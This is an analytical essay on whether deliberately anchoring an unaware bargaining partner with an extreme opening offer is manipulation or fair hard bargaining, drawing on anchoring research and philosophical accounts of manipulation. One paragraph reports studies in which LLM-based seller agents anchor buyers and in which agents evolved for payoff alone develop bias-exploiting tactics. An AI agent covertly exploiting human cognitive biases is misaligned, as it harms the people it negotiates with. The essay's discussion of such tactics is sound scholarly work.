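# Using anchoring against an unaware bargaining counterpart: manipulation or legitimate hard bargaining?

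## A high opening offer and the dispute over it

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgments to move toward a number they encountered earlier, even when that number carries little or no information. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and negotiation teachers became interested because most price negotiations start with someone naming a figure. A bargainer who knows about the effect can name an extreme figure to shift the other side's sense of a reasonable price without their noticing. Some people call this manipulation, while others consider it ordinary haggling informed by psychology.

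A used-car sale can illustrate the dispute. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $7,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $10,000. The buyer thinks the car is worth about $8,000, but she would pay more because she needs one this week. Neither knows the other's limit. The seller opens at $12,000.

Negotiation researchers call each of these limits a reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still rather deal than walk away. The range between them, here $7,000 to $10,000, is the bargaining zone, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School calls the zone of possible agreement. Any price inside it leaves both people better off than no sale, but each extra dollar the seller gets is one the buyer pays. At $8,000, she does $2,000 better than her limit and he does $1,000 better than his. At $9,000, those figures are reversed.

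The $12,000 lies outside the zone, so the buyer will refuse it, and the seller probably expects her to. But if the offer leads her to counter at $8,500 instead of $7,500, the seller has still gained from it. The $12,000 is then the anchor, and its influence on her judgment is the anchoring effect.

Hard bargaining means seeking the best terms for one's own side through openly competitive moves, such as high demands and slow concessions, without lies or threats of unlawful harm. A very high opening offer is one of the most standard examples. The economists de Haan and Linde (2022) note in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining* that the Harvard program lists "extreme demands" first among hard-bargaining tactics.

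### Six versions of the sale

Small changes to the story make a large difference to how people judge it, so it helps to fix six versions.

- Case A: the seller asks $12,000 in simple hope. He has never heard of anchoring and thinks somebody might pay it.
- Case B: the seller asks $12,000 because he knows that a high first number will pull the buyer's estimate upward, and he knows that she is unaware of this.
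- Case C: before any price comes up, the seller works an unrelated "12,000" into the small talk, such as the attendance at a football match.
- Case D: the seller asks $12,000 and mentions a rival bid that he has made up.
- Case E: the seller asks $12,000 and tells the buyer that he is starting high because high first numbers drag people's estimates up.
- Case F: the same as B, except that an AI agent picks the number. An AI agent here is an AI system that makes and answers offers for someone else, its principal.

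In cases A and B, the seller says the same words, the buyer's estimate moves by the same amount, and they agree on the same price. Only the seller's reason for picking the number differs. So anyone who calls B manipulation and A innocent has to hold that a seller's private thought can change what kind of act he performs. That claim needs an argument, though it isn't absurd, since the law distinguishes murder from accident partly by what the killer had in mind.

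The definition of hard bargaining excludes case D because the seller lies. Case C is a doubtful fit because the buyer cannot recognise a remark about football as a bargaining move. Case B is hard to classify because the demand is open but the reason for it is hidden.

Case F is no longer purely hypothetical. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an experiment in which people haggled over a car price with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and reached a deal about 60% of the time. The simulations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) include a seller that opens above its target price to anchor the buyer. In *EvoEmo* (2025), also a simulation, an evolutionary procedure selected seller agents for their payoff, with little or no penalty for how they achieved it, and the tactics that emerged target cognitive biases.

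### The wheel of fortune

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, which did not involve bargaining, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The wheel looked random, but the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, as Orr and Guthrie (2006) note in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

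Researchers express the size of such a shift with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean the wheel had no effect on estimates, and an index of 1 would mean estimates moved point for point with it. If the car buyer responded to asking prices at the rate found in the wheel experiment, an opening of $12,000 instead of $9,000 would raise her estimate of the car's value by roughly $1,100. This figure is only an illustration, because the experiment used a trivia question and a buyer's estimate may differ from the price she pays.

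The participants had no reason to think that the wheel's number contained any information about Africa, whereas an asking price may well be informative, but it comes from someone who wants the buyer's money. De Haan and Linde tested whether people discount a number when its source is self-interested. Participants acting as producers first considered whether to ask more or less than a given number, and then set a take-it-or-leave-it price. For one group the number was random, and for another it came from a person who stood to gain from a low price and had no private information to reveal. The number influenced prices in both groups, and de Haan and Linde found no sign that the self-interested number had a weaker effect. With only about thirty prices in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against the idea that buyers are safe simply because they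 know the seller wants a high price.

### Teaching people to do it on purpose

Case B describes what a good deal of professional advice recommends. In *Heuristics and Biases at the Bargaining Table* (2004), the law professors Guthrie and Korobkin first explain how negotiators can correct their own mental shortcuts, and then how they can exploit the shortcuts of others "for personal gain". *The Advantages of Bias at the Negotiation Table* (2014), a summary from the Harvard program, draws four tools from their work: opening with an extreme offer, citing conveniently chosen comparisons, framing the deal as a gain, and placing the preferred option next to worse ones. For example, a defendant who wants to settle for $30,000 might offer a choice between that sum now, $10,000 a year for three years, and a $30,000 payment to charity, so that the cash looks good by comparison. According to the summary,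 an extreme offer will "actually change the other side's beliefs" about what an appropriate agreement would be, so its purpose goes beyond looking tough or leaving room for concessions.

Orr and Guthrie pooled the results of 16 articles on simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the final outcome. The correlation was 0.54 where the person receiving the anchor had little information and 0.38 where that person knew something about the other side's position. They mistakenly explain the overall figure as about fifty cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer, but a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one changes with the other. They conclude from these results that negotiators who know about anchoring should use it. Other advisers recommend the highest number that one can support with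 some argument, but Orr and Guthrie add that negotiators might gain from "even positions that they cannot possibly justify". They expect this to work best against a counterpart who is inexperienced and knows little about the item's value, and who is therefore least able to protect themselves. In the same article, they discuss how to defend against anchoring, call its effects "pernicious" and warn that being aware of them is not enough to stop them.

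*The tactical utilization of cognitive biases in negotiations* proposes seven such tactics, all of which bias the counterpart's decisions by altering her information without changing her incentives. A discount would change what the car buyer stands to gain from the deal, whereas the anchor changes only how she judges the price. The car, her budget and her alternatives stay the same.

Practicing lawyers get similar guidance. Business Law Today's *An Introduction to Behavioral Economics and Negotiations* (2017), from the American Bar Association's business section, tells them that exploiting anchoring requires moving quickly, before the other party settles on its own anchor. Zacks (2015), in *Contract Review*, observes that whoever writes the first draft of a contract may gain by understanding the opposing attorney's predictable biases.

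The advice may not benefit even the person who follows it. According to *Winning a battle but losing the war*, people who had faced the tactic were less willing to negotiate with the same person again. In a market experiment, the tactic reduced total profits because more negotiations collapsed and the others took longer. A private seller with only one car to sell has little reason to worry about either effect.

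### Manipulation or hard bargaining

The argument that the seller in case B manipulates the buyer is that he gives her no reason to believe the car is worth more. He could have shown her the service history, but instead he picked a number to distort her estimate, and he is counting on her not to notice. On this view, if she pays more, it is because he distorted her judgment. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes, held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". That description comes close to fitting tactics like the seller's, which bias decisions without changing incentives.

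The defender of hard bargaining replies that the seller only named a price, without lying or making a threat. The buyer can counter at $5,000, look up similar cars on her phone, or leave, and as long as she sticks to her limit, any deal she signs is better for her than no deal. She presumably knows that people selling used cars start high. *First Offers in Negotiations* also points out that "someone must go first", and a first offer of $9,000 would influence her judgment too. The business ethicists Dees and Cramton (1991) argue in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* that moral obligations in business rest on trust that others will keep to the same rules, and that they weaken where there are no grounds for that trust. On this view, a seller owes little restraint to a buyer who may be about to lowball him.

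Some number had to come first, but that does not excuse choosing one in order to distort the counterpart's judgment. Philosophers developed the well-known reply to this argument in debates about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice appears that steer people without forcing them. Some defenders of nudges argue that every way of presenting a choice steers people somewhere, so choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that plainly does not excuse this bump.

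This defeats the argument from inevitability, but I doubt it settles the case of the car sale. The buyer and the seller both came to negotiate the price, whereas train passengers don't board to shove each other. The harder issue is whether the buyer, by coming to negotiate, also accepted an influence she cannot detect.

### Two questions

Much of the disagreement comes from answering two questions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Everyday language blurs the two because calling someone manipulative is already a criticism. The negotiation-training company Karrass (2025) says that anchoring "isn't inherently manipulative" and that it depends on how and why negotiators use it. This could be a claim about what manipulation is or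 about when a high opening offer is acceptable.

Whether a tactic is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions. A person might grant that the seller in case B manipulates the buyer and still think it permissible because both sides are entitled to try. Another might deny that it is manipulation but condemn it as exploitation, meaning that he takes unfair advantage of her ignorance, even though the deal leaves her better off. In case D, the invented bid may be wrong simply because it is a lie, whether or not it is also manipulative.

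The answers to the two questions constrain each other, however. If manipulation covers every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and if manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. According to the encyclopedia, few would accept this. It would rule out even a long silence after an offer or a show of reluctance, since neither is rational persuasion. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to either allow that some manipulation is acceptable or define manipulation more narrowly.

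Whether case B counts as manipulation under a narrower definition depends partly on why the buyer raises her estimate. If she takes $12,000 as evidence about the car, she is at least responding to a reason, though perhaps a poor one. The people who watched the wheel had no such reason, but their estimates still moved.

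## How an opening number changes a judgment

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens but disagree about why. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) lists five candidate explanations, and at least two more matter for bargaining. The explanations differ on what happens in the buyer's mind when the seller asks $12,000 for a car. She may be weighing evidence about the car, weighing it badly, or not thinking about the car at all.

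### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too early. Epley and Gilovich later described how people adjust: they check whether the current value is plausible, move some distance if it isn't, and repeat until they reach a plausible value. Since people usually find a range of values plausible, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor.

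Suppose the buyer would find any value between $7,000 and $9,500 plausible. If she starts at $12,000 and comes down in steps of $500, she stops at $9,500. If she starts at $5,000 and goes up, she stops at $7,000, even though she knows the same things about the car. On this account she is reasoning, but badly, because she settles for the first plausible value instead of looking for the best one.

*The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) summarises some of the older evidence for this explanation. Anchoring was stronger in people who were drunk or had to keep something else in memory, which makes sense if adjusting takes effort. Frech and colleagues (2020) had people record each step of their adjustment in a price negotiation. The steps led away from the anchor and got smaller.

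*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test of the idea that people need time to move away from an anchor. If they do, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. The four preregistered studies included 898 people in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either half or double the true figure, and about half of them had only two minutes for thirty rivers. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than the low hints did, but hurrying people made no reliable difference. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

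The hurried group in the river study may not have spent less time on each river, since most of them answered only 12 to 17 of the thirty questions and the group did not report feeling more rushed. Another of the four studies recruited only 60 of the 100 people it needed. Still, the pooled estimate allows for only a small effect, and an earlier replication by Röseler and a different group of colleagues (2022) found that mental load did not matter either. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model but keep the idea of adjustment, and they suggest that people may move back toward the anchor as well as away from it.

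People might also stop adjusting too early because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies, with 5,279 participants, that support this explanation. It fits haggling fairly well, since a buyer who thinks the car is worth $8,000 may hesitate if she has to name a figure at least $4,000 below the seller's.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) defend stopping adjustment early as a rational use of limited thinking time. Each further adjustment takes time and effort but adds less accuracy than the one before, so eventually another adjustment is not worth making. They found that people relied on anchors more when they were penalized for taking longer, although Röseler and colleagues doubt that the set-up was similar enough to ordinary anchoring experiments to count.

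On this view, the buyer is reasoning about as well as a busy person can. But the argument works best when the starting point is arbitrary, because errors in opposite directions then roughly cancel out over many judgments. The seller picks a starting point that makes her err in his favour every time. She may then lose far more by stopping early than she saves in effort, and a rational buyer would need to allow for who chose the number.

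### What comes to mind

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed a different explanation, which they called selective accessibility. To judge whether the car could be worth $12,000, the buyer looks for facts that would make it true, such as the low mileage and the new tyres. When she then settles on her own figure, those facts come to mind more easily than the rust under the doors. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four studies in support of these two steps.

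On this account, she reasons from a lopsided selection of true and relevant facts. If asked why she thought the car was worth $9,000, she could honestly cite its mileage and tyres, but she would leave out the reason those facts came to mind first.

The evidence for selective accessibility has become less favourable since then. Harris and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for it in five experiments, four using what they considered a signature test and one using another method, though anchoring itself was robust. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Štěpán Bahník asked people to compare something with an anchor and then give an example of that kind of thing. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind.

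Röseler and colleagues say that such results have falsified the selective accessibility model, but that seems too strong. Harris and colleagues also concluded that some of the earlier tests had a weak theoretical basis, so failing such a test is only weak evidence against the model. More recently, *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that anchoring on one quantity changed beliefs about that quantity in particular and that the change was not momentary, both of which the model predicts.

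### How numbers feel

Frederick and Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor may change how large or small other numbers seem without changing a person's opinion of the object. On this account, the buyer who hears $12,000 still thinks the car is decent but unremarkable, but $8,000 now sounds low, so she needs a bigger number to express the same opinion. Mochon and Frederick found that asking people to compare an anchor with the price of a GPS device moved their estimates for a camera about as much as asking them to compare it with the camera's own price. Selective accessibility is hard to reconcile with this result, since thinking about the GPS device should not bring facts about the camera to mind.

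In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) reasoned that if an anchor only distorts the scale for a moment, other numbers on the same scale should soon undo the effect. He had 512 people in Prague compare the size of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, each with a random number of metres from a simulated slot machine. They estimated the sizes only after making all the comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

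Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, while the anchor for the previous object had no detectable effect. Bahník acknowledges that people may have formed an estimate when they first saw the anchor and remembered it later. Even so, distortion of the scale probably isn't the main cause of ordinary anchoring.

If it does play a part, the buyer raises her number without reasoning about the car. She makes a kind of error in translating her opinion into a price. That error would be harmless on a questionnaire, but in a negotiation it can make her pay more.

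The simplest explanation of anchoring is numeric priming. A number someone has just seen is easier to think of, so it influences their next numerical answer. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, reported that an uninformative number could influence people who never compared it with the thing they were estimating, if they paid enough attention to the number. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* recounts a finding that people give higher estimates after "7,300 m" than after "7.3 km", which is another sign that the digits themselves matter.

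If priming explains the buyer's higher estimate, she reached it without any reasoning. This explanation matters most for case C, where the seller mentions a football crowd of 12,000 before any talk of price. The buyer has no reason to compare the size of the crowd with the price of the car, so the number could hardly affect her estimate except through priming.

But the replication record for such stray numbers is poor. Röseler and another group of colleagues (2021) tried twice, with large samples, to reproduce anchoring by numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice, and failed both times. Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested whether incidental numbers in the surroundings bias price estimates, and Röseler and colleagues cite the results as part of the evidence against earlier accounts of anchoring. The football crowd is also measured in people, not dollars. According to Bahník, an anchor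 on one scale usually doesn't influence an estimate on another, though Harris and Speekenbrink found conditions under which it can. So the seller's tactic in case C may well not work.

### Taking the offer as information

These explanations mostly leave out the buyer's reasoning about the seller. People normally have some reason for the numbers they mention, and she might ask why he said $12,000. Perhaps the car is better than it looks, or he has another buyer, or he is stubborn and won't go below $9,500. If she concludes any of this from his offer, she is reasoning from evidence, even if he has misled her about how strong that evidence is.

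In *Tandem Anchoring*, Ames and Mason studied offers in the form of a range, such as "$11,000 to $12,000", and found evidence that people take both ends as signals of the other side's reservation price. They also found signs that a range made extreme counteroffers seem less polite. A car buyer might therefore raise her counteroffer to avoid being rude, without changing her estimate of the car's value.

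Buyers also think of arguments against an offer. The Program on Negotiation's *The Anchoring Bias Can Get Talks off to a Strong Start* describes an experiment by Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy in which a seller asked $190,000 for an apartment and sometimes added a justification, such as a recent renovation. When he did, buyers who had the facts about the apartment fresh in mind made lower counteroffers than buyers who had been distracted by an unrelated task. The justification seems to have prompted the first group to think of objections.

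Inference cannot be the whole explanation, because people also respond to uninformative numbers. In some experiments, the numbers came from the digits of participants' own social security numbers, and the participants knew it. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, treat this response to uninformative numbers as a basic feature of anchoring. Inference probably still contributes, since a meta-analysis that de Haan and Linde cite found larger effects for anchors that might contain information. An opening offer could easily work in several of these ways at once, and the mix could differ between buyers.

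### Separating information from error

An asking price can be informative, so a buyer can reasonably adjust their estimate somewhat toward it. A calculation with invented figures can show how much. Real buyers don't do this calculation, but it gives a standard to compare their judgments with.

Before the seller speaks, the buyer thinks the car is worth $8,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000, meaning that she would be mildly surprised if she were $1,000 off. She expects sellers to inflate their opening price by about $3,000, so she should read an opening price of $12,000 as a signal that the car is worth $9,000. But sellers vary in how much they inflate and in how well they know their cars, so this signal is less precise than her own estimate and has a standard deviation of $2,000.

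The standard rule for combining two such estimates gives each a weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weight on the seller's signal comes to

1,000² / (1,000² + 2,000²) = 0.2

The signal is $1,000 above her own estimate, so she should raise her estimate by 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, to $8,200. If she raises it to $8,900 instead, $200 of the change is a proper response to information and the remaining $700 is error.

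Nobody could tell from the figures alone what caused the error. If the buyer forgot to allow for inflated openings and took $12,000 at face value, the same rule would put her at $8,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $8,800, which would explain $600 of the $700 error. She would have reasoned about the seller but left out something she knew. Another buyer might reach $8,900 because the number influenced her estimate without her thinking about sellers at all.

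How far the buyer should move also depends on how the seller chose his price. In case A he hopes to get $12,000, so the number probably reflects some of his opinion of the car. In case B he chose it for its effect on her, so it may contain very little information about the car. If this raised the standard deviation of the signal from $2,000 to $4,000, the weight would fall to about 0.06, and a buyer who knew this should move only to about $8,060. She ends up at $8,900 in both cases, so more of the movement is error in case B.

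An anchor may shift a buyer's reservation price, the most she is willing to pay, as well as her estimate of the car's value. Suppose an opening price of $12,000 raises her limit from $10,000 to $10,500, and she then buys at $10,200. She has stayed within her new limit but paid $200 more than the car was worth to her before she heard the opening price. We therefore can't assume that any deal she accepts leaves her better off unless her limit stays the same throughout the negotiation.

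The evidence on this point is mixed. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number changed what people were willing to pay for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. But Bahník cites work by Yoon and Fong in which anchors still influenced what people thought goods were worth to them eight weeks later. If that holds for cars, sleeping on the offer may not restore the buyer's original limit.

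### When the number comes from the other side

Hardly any experiments isolate anchoring from the other effects of an opening offer. De Haan and Linde made the most direct attempt by comparing random numbers with numbers chosen out of self-interest. In Maastricht, 462 participants played for money in groups of three, each made up of a producer and two retailers who shared their profits. The producer knew her production cost and could ask for between 0 and 1,100 points. One retailer, who knew what he could resell the good for, accepted or refused her price, and if he refused, everyone got nothing. The other retailer was passive.

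The experiment had five versions. In one, the producer saw no number before setting her price. In another, she saw a number that a computer had drawn at random. In the other three, the number came from the passive retailer without knowledge of the resale price, from the passive retailer with that knowledge, or from the retailer who would accept or reject her offer. Everyone knew which procedure was in use.

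When the number was random, each extra point raised the producer's price by about 0.22 points. When the number came from a retailer who had no private knowledge, each extra point raised the price by about 0.43 points. This difference could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −0.08 to 0.50, so the self-interested number might have had a somewhat weaker effect than the random one, but probably not much weaker.

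If producers were trying to work out what the retailer knew, they should have responded more strongly to informed retailers than to uninformed ones. Instead, the estimated response was about 0.33 for the informed passive retailer and 0.31 for the informed retailer who bargained, both slightly below the estimate for the uninformed retailer. This comparison is weak because each version had so few producers, but it doesn't support the idea that they were inferring hidden information from the numbers. They could have learned little that way, since the informed retailers' numbers had no significant connection with the resale price.

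The retailers did not clearly gain from being able to send a number. Their average profit was 35 to 41 points when a retailer sent the number, 35 when there was no number and 84 when a computer drew one, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. De Haan and Linde suggest that retailers, on average, did not realise what they could do with the number. The producers were also new to the game and played it only once, and other experiments show that anchoring fades as traders gain experience. This limits how far the result applies to professionals. But the game is fairly close to a used-car sale, where the seller may bargain every week and the buyer once in ten years.

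De Haan and Linde also found that producers who were more susceptible to anchors in three general-knowledge questions, including one on the distance from Oxford to Cambridge, tended to be more susceptible in the bargaining game. If this correlation is real, the two tasks probably involve the same effect. However, three answers give a very noisy measure of each person's susceptibility.

Research on actual first offers is broader but less able to separate causes. Petrowsky and Loschelder (2025) note that final prices tend to be higher when the seller opens than when the buyer does, but that some studies have found disadvantages in going first. A first offer can reveal how eager or well informed a person is, and the other side can use that. In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, buyers who used anchoring made higher profits on the deal, but the experiment does not show whether anchoring changed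 the sellers' estimates or only made them expect a tough opponent.

### Whether people notice

The buyer hears the $12,000 and can see that it is high, but she may not notice how far it has moved her own estimate. In the best-known study of this effect, *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect a house and read a packet of information about it. The listing price varied between packets. Agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly, but few acknowledged relying on the listing price.

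This suggests that even professionals can miss the influence, but their answers are not conclusive. Agents are supposed to value a house independently, so an agent who noticed she was relying on the listing price might not want to admit it. An agent might also have deliberately used the listing price as evidence about the house but considered it too minor to mention.

Researchers have also tested whether warning people about an anchor removes its pull. Wilson and colleagues found that people who were warned still had trouble avoiding the influence. Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported that warnings helped with anchors that people came up with themselves, such as starting from 0°C to guess the freezing point of vodka, but not with anchors that someone else supplied. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2022 replication that found no effect of either forewarning or mental load. Neither the 2005 study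 nor the replication gives evidence that a warning would help a buyer, since her anchor comes from the seller.

More thorough teaching may work better, though few car buyers will have had it. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports experiments with 410 developers, some of whom attended a workshop on judgment biases before estimating their own productivity. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 1.19 standard deviations among those who had not attended and 0.72 among those who had, so the workshop reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

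The most practical remedy is to list reasons why the anchor is inappropriate, rather than just try to be careful. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked experts to estimate the value of a car and had some of them list such reasons first, which reduced the anchor's effect. The remedy follows from selective accessibility, because it brings to mind facts that people overlooked because of the anchor, though it might work for other reasons too.

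In case E, the seller announces the tactic. The buyer then knows that his price carries almost no information about the car, so she should go back to about $8,000. The forewarning experiments suggest that she will probably stay somewhat above that unless she also thinks about the rust.

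## Whether the influence is hidden or goes around reason

An opening offer can raise the buyer's estimate without her noticing, and some of the effect probably remains even if she is warned. Many philosophers think something like this makes an influence manipulative. They focus on how the influence reaches the decision. It may go around the person's reasoning, escape her notice, or put something into her reasoning that doesn't belong there. Whether the opening offer in the car sale is manipulative depends on which of these descriptions is used.

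### The subliminal advertisement

On the strictest account, manipulation bypasses rational agency, changing what someone decides without engaging their own weighing of reasons. The usual example is an imaginary message saying "Drink Coke" that is shown too briefly for anyone to see and makes people buy Coke without any thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clear case of manipulation, but adds that real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that way.

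The subliminal message is supposed to produce the purchase by itself, whereas the seller's $12,000 anchor corrupts one input to a decision that the buyer still makes. She hears the figure, decides that it is too high, thinks about what she can afford and makes a counteroffer. Even if numeric priming moved her estimate without any reasoning, that estimate is only one of the things she considers before she names a price.

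The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, which engages motives the target isn't conscious of. An anchor doesn't do that either. A car buyer knows that she wants to pay as little as possible, and the anchor doesn't change this motive.

So case B passes the strict test, but so does nearly everything else. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics that someone might try once honest reasons have failed, including guilt trips, constant nagging and gaslighting. People readily call these manipulation, yet none of them completely bypasses the other person's reasoning. Passing the test therefore does little to show that a car seller isn't being manipulative.

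Case C is most like the advertisement. The evidence on stray numbers makes it doubtful that the football crowd of 12,000 affects the buyer at all. If it does, it changes her estimate without her treating it as a fact about the car. She would still think about the price before paying it.

In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) describe weaker senses of bypassing reason, which they take from the philosopher Moti Gorin. One is to put a person into a state in which she can't reason properly. Another is to stop her reasoning from doing its job, for instance by leading her to a conclusion that her own information doesn't support. An anchor doesn't put a counterpart into a state like panic, but it may well stop her reasoning from doing its job.

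### What the buyer can't see

A more promising idea is that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits cognitive biases well, because many of them seem to depend on fast, automatic processes that people cannot observe in themselves. *The Concept of Manipulation* (Ware 1981) gives an early version, in which the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. The buyer in case B easily meets that condition. But people understand very few of the influences on them, and a buyer who warms to a seller's friendly voice probably couldn't explain that either.

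Alan Strudler (2005) proposed a more exacting condition. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he says that changing a person's behaviour through a chain of events is manipulation if the chain works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Applying this to case B means asking what would happen if the buyer knew everything.

Suppose the $12,000 raises her estimate from $8,000 to $8,900 when she is unaware of the tactic, and would still raise it to $8,500 if she understood what he was doing. Then only $400 of the $900 increase depends on her ignorance. These figures are invented, but the experiments with warnings suggest that the real split could be similar. The more anchoring still works on people who know about it, the less well it fits Strudler's condition, which requires that a tactic work only because its target is unaware of it. But the seller wants a higher price, and a buyer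 who saw through him might walk away in annoyance regardless of her estimate, so getting that price may still depend on her ignorance. Strudler also offers his condition as sufficient for manipulation, not as a complete definition, so a tactic that fails it could still be manipulative.

The most influential account of manipulation as hidden influence is *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert, in this sense, if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The paper is about online platforms, but its examples of exploitable biases include strategically "anchoring" someone's frame of reference.

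The influence in Case B seems to be hidden, though this depends on what must be hidden from the buyer. Jongepier and Klenk note that a manipulator might hide his intention, the process of influence or its outcome. In the car sale, the buyer knows the number and that the seller wants a high price. She probably also knows that sellers start high to leave room to come down. But she does not know that the number is changing what she thinks the car is worth. This is harder for her to spot because she already has a true but incomplete explanation for the high price, and so has no reason to look for another.

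The counterpart in case B could learn about anchoring in two minutes on her phone, but it would be much harder for her to find out how it has affected her own estimate. Unless she wrote down a figure before she arrived, she can't compare her estimate with the one she would have reached without the anchor. Susser and colleagues ask whether the target could become aware of what is affecting this particular decision, so being able to learn about anchoring in general is not enough, and by that standard the influence is hidden.

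In case A, the hopeful seller's $12,000 figure influences the buyer just as much, and she is just as unaware of it. Their definition excludes him only because he doesn't intend the influence, so hiddenness doesn't distinguish the two sellers.

The usual objection to this view is that plenty of manipulation is obvious. In Anne Barnhill's example, which Jongepier and Klenk repeat, the target of a guilt trip sees what is going on, feels guilty anyway and gives in. Susser and colleagues reply that people who guilt-trip others this way are usually trying to be covert and failing, so strictly speaking they have only attempted manipulation. That may be right about some guilt trips, but a parent who says "after all I've done for you" is not hiding much. Another reply is to call open guilt-tripping a mild form of coercion. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people complain that advertisements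 are manipulative even when they see through them, and this does not sound like a misuse of the word.

If the objection succeeds, an influence can be manipulative without being hidden. That doesn't help the seller in case B, whose influence is hidden. He needs an example of influence that is hidden, exploits a weakness and is still innocent.

Waxing the car before the viewing might be one. Suppose the seller does it because he knows that buyers take a shiny car for a well-maintained one without realising that they do. He is targeting a weakness in the buyer's judgment, and she would find the effect about as hard to detect as an anchor's. A definition that covers case B seems to cover the wax as well. Susser and colleagues could accept this, since they think that a cafeteria which puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, and that the benefit may justify it. But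 if waxing a car is manipulation, the charge is mild, and someone could bring it against the seller without thinking he had done anything wrong.

### Hidden intentions

Other philosophers focus on whether the manipulator hides his purpose. A person who knows that someone is influencing her but mistakes his purpose may not ask whether she should resist. Belohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception in which the manipulator projects intentions that differ from his real ones.

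The seller in case B presents himself as wanting a high price for his car, and he does want one. He would take $12,000 if the buyer agreed to it on the spot. He doesn't tell her that he also means to shift her estimate, but withholding one aim is different from pretending to have another, so the case doesn't clearly meet Belohrad's condition.

The seller's anchor would meet this condition if he added, in the tone of a helpful friend, that he only wanted the buyer to have a realistic idea of the market. The number and its effect on her could stay the same, but he would be posing as an adviser. Cases C and D fit for a similar reason, since the seller pretends to be making conversation in C and passing on news of a rival buyer in D.

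Gregory Whitfield's definition (2020), which the encyclopedia also quotes, gives a different result. It covers attempts to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks she wants, by methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions toward her. Case B fits it very well because the sellers in cases A and B behave identically, so the intention in case B is about as deniable as an intention can be. If the buyer accused the seller of playing on her psychology, he could answer that he had only hoped to get $12,000, which the seller in case A would say truthfully.

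But only one of his two intentions is deniable, since he could never plausibly deny wanting her to pay more than she would like. It isn't clear which intention Whitfield's definition is about. If any deniable purpose is enough, the definition also covers a seller who feigns indifference or delays returning a call so as not to seem keen. Much ordinary bargaining would then count as manipulation, and case B would not stand out from it.

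The view that manipulation requires hidden intentions also has counterexamples. As the encyclopedia observes, a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny his purpose, but the teenager couldn't, and his nagging works anyway.

### Influence that is not a reason

Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions suggests that manipulation need not be hidden. On this reading, an influence can work openly through a person's deliberation and still be manipulative if it introduces something non-rational. Anchoring is then manipulative to the extent that the number moves the buyer further than it should as evidence. In the earlier calculation for case B, the $12,000 figure justified a rise of about $60, but she moved by $900.

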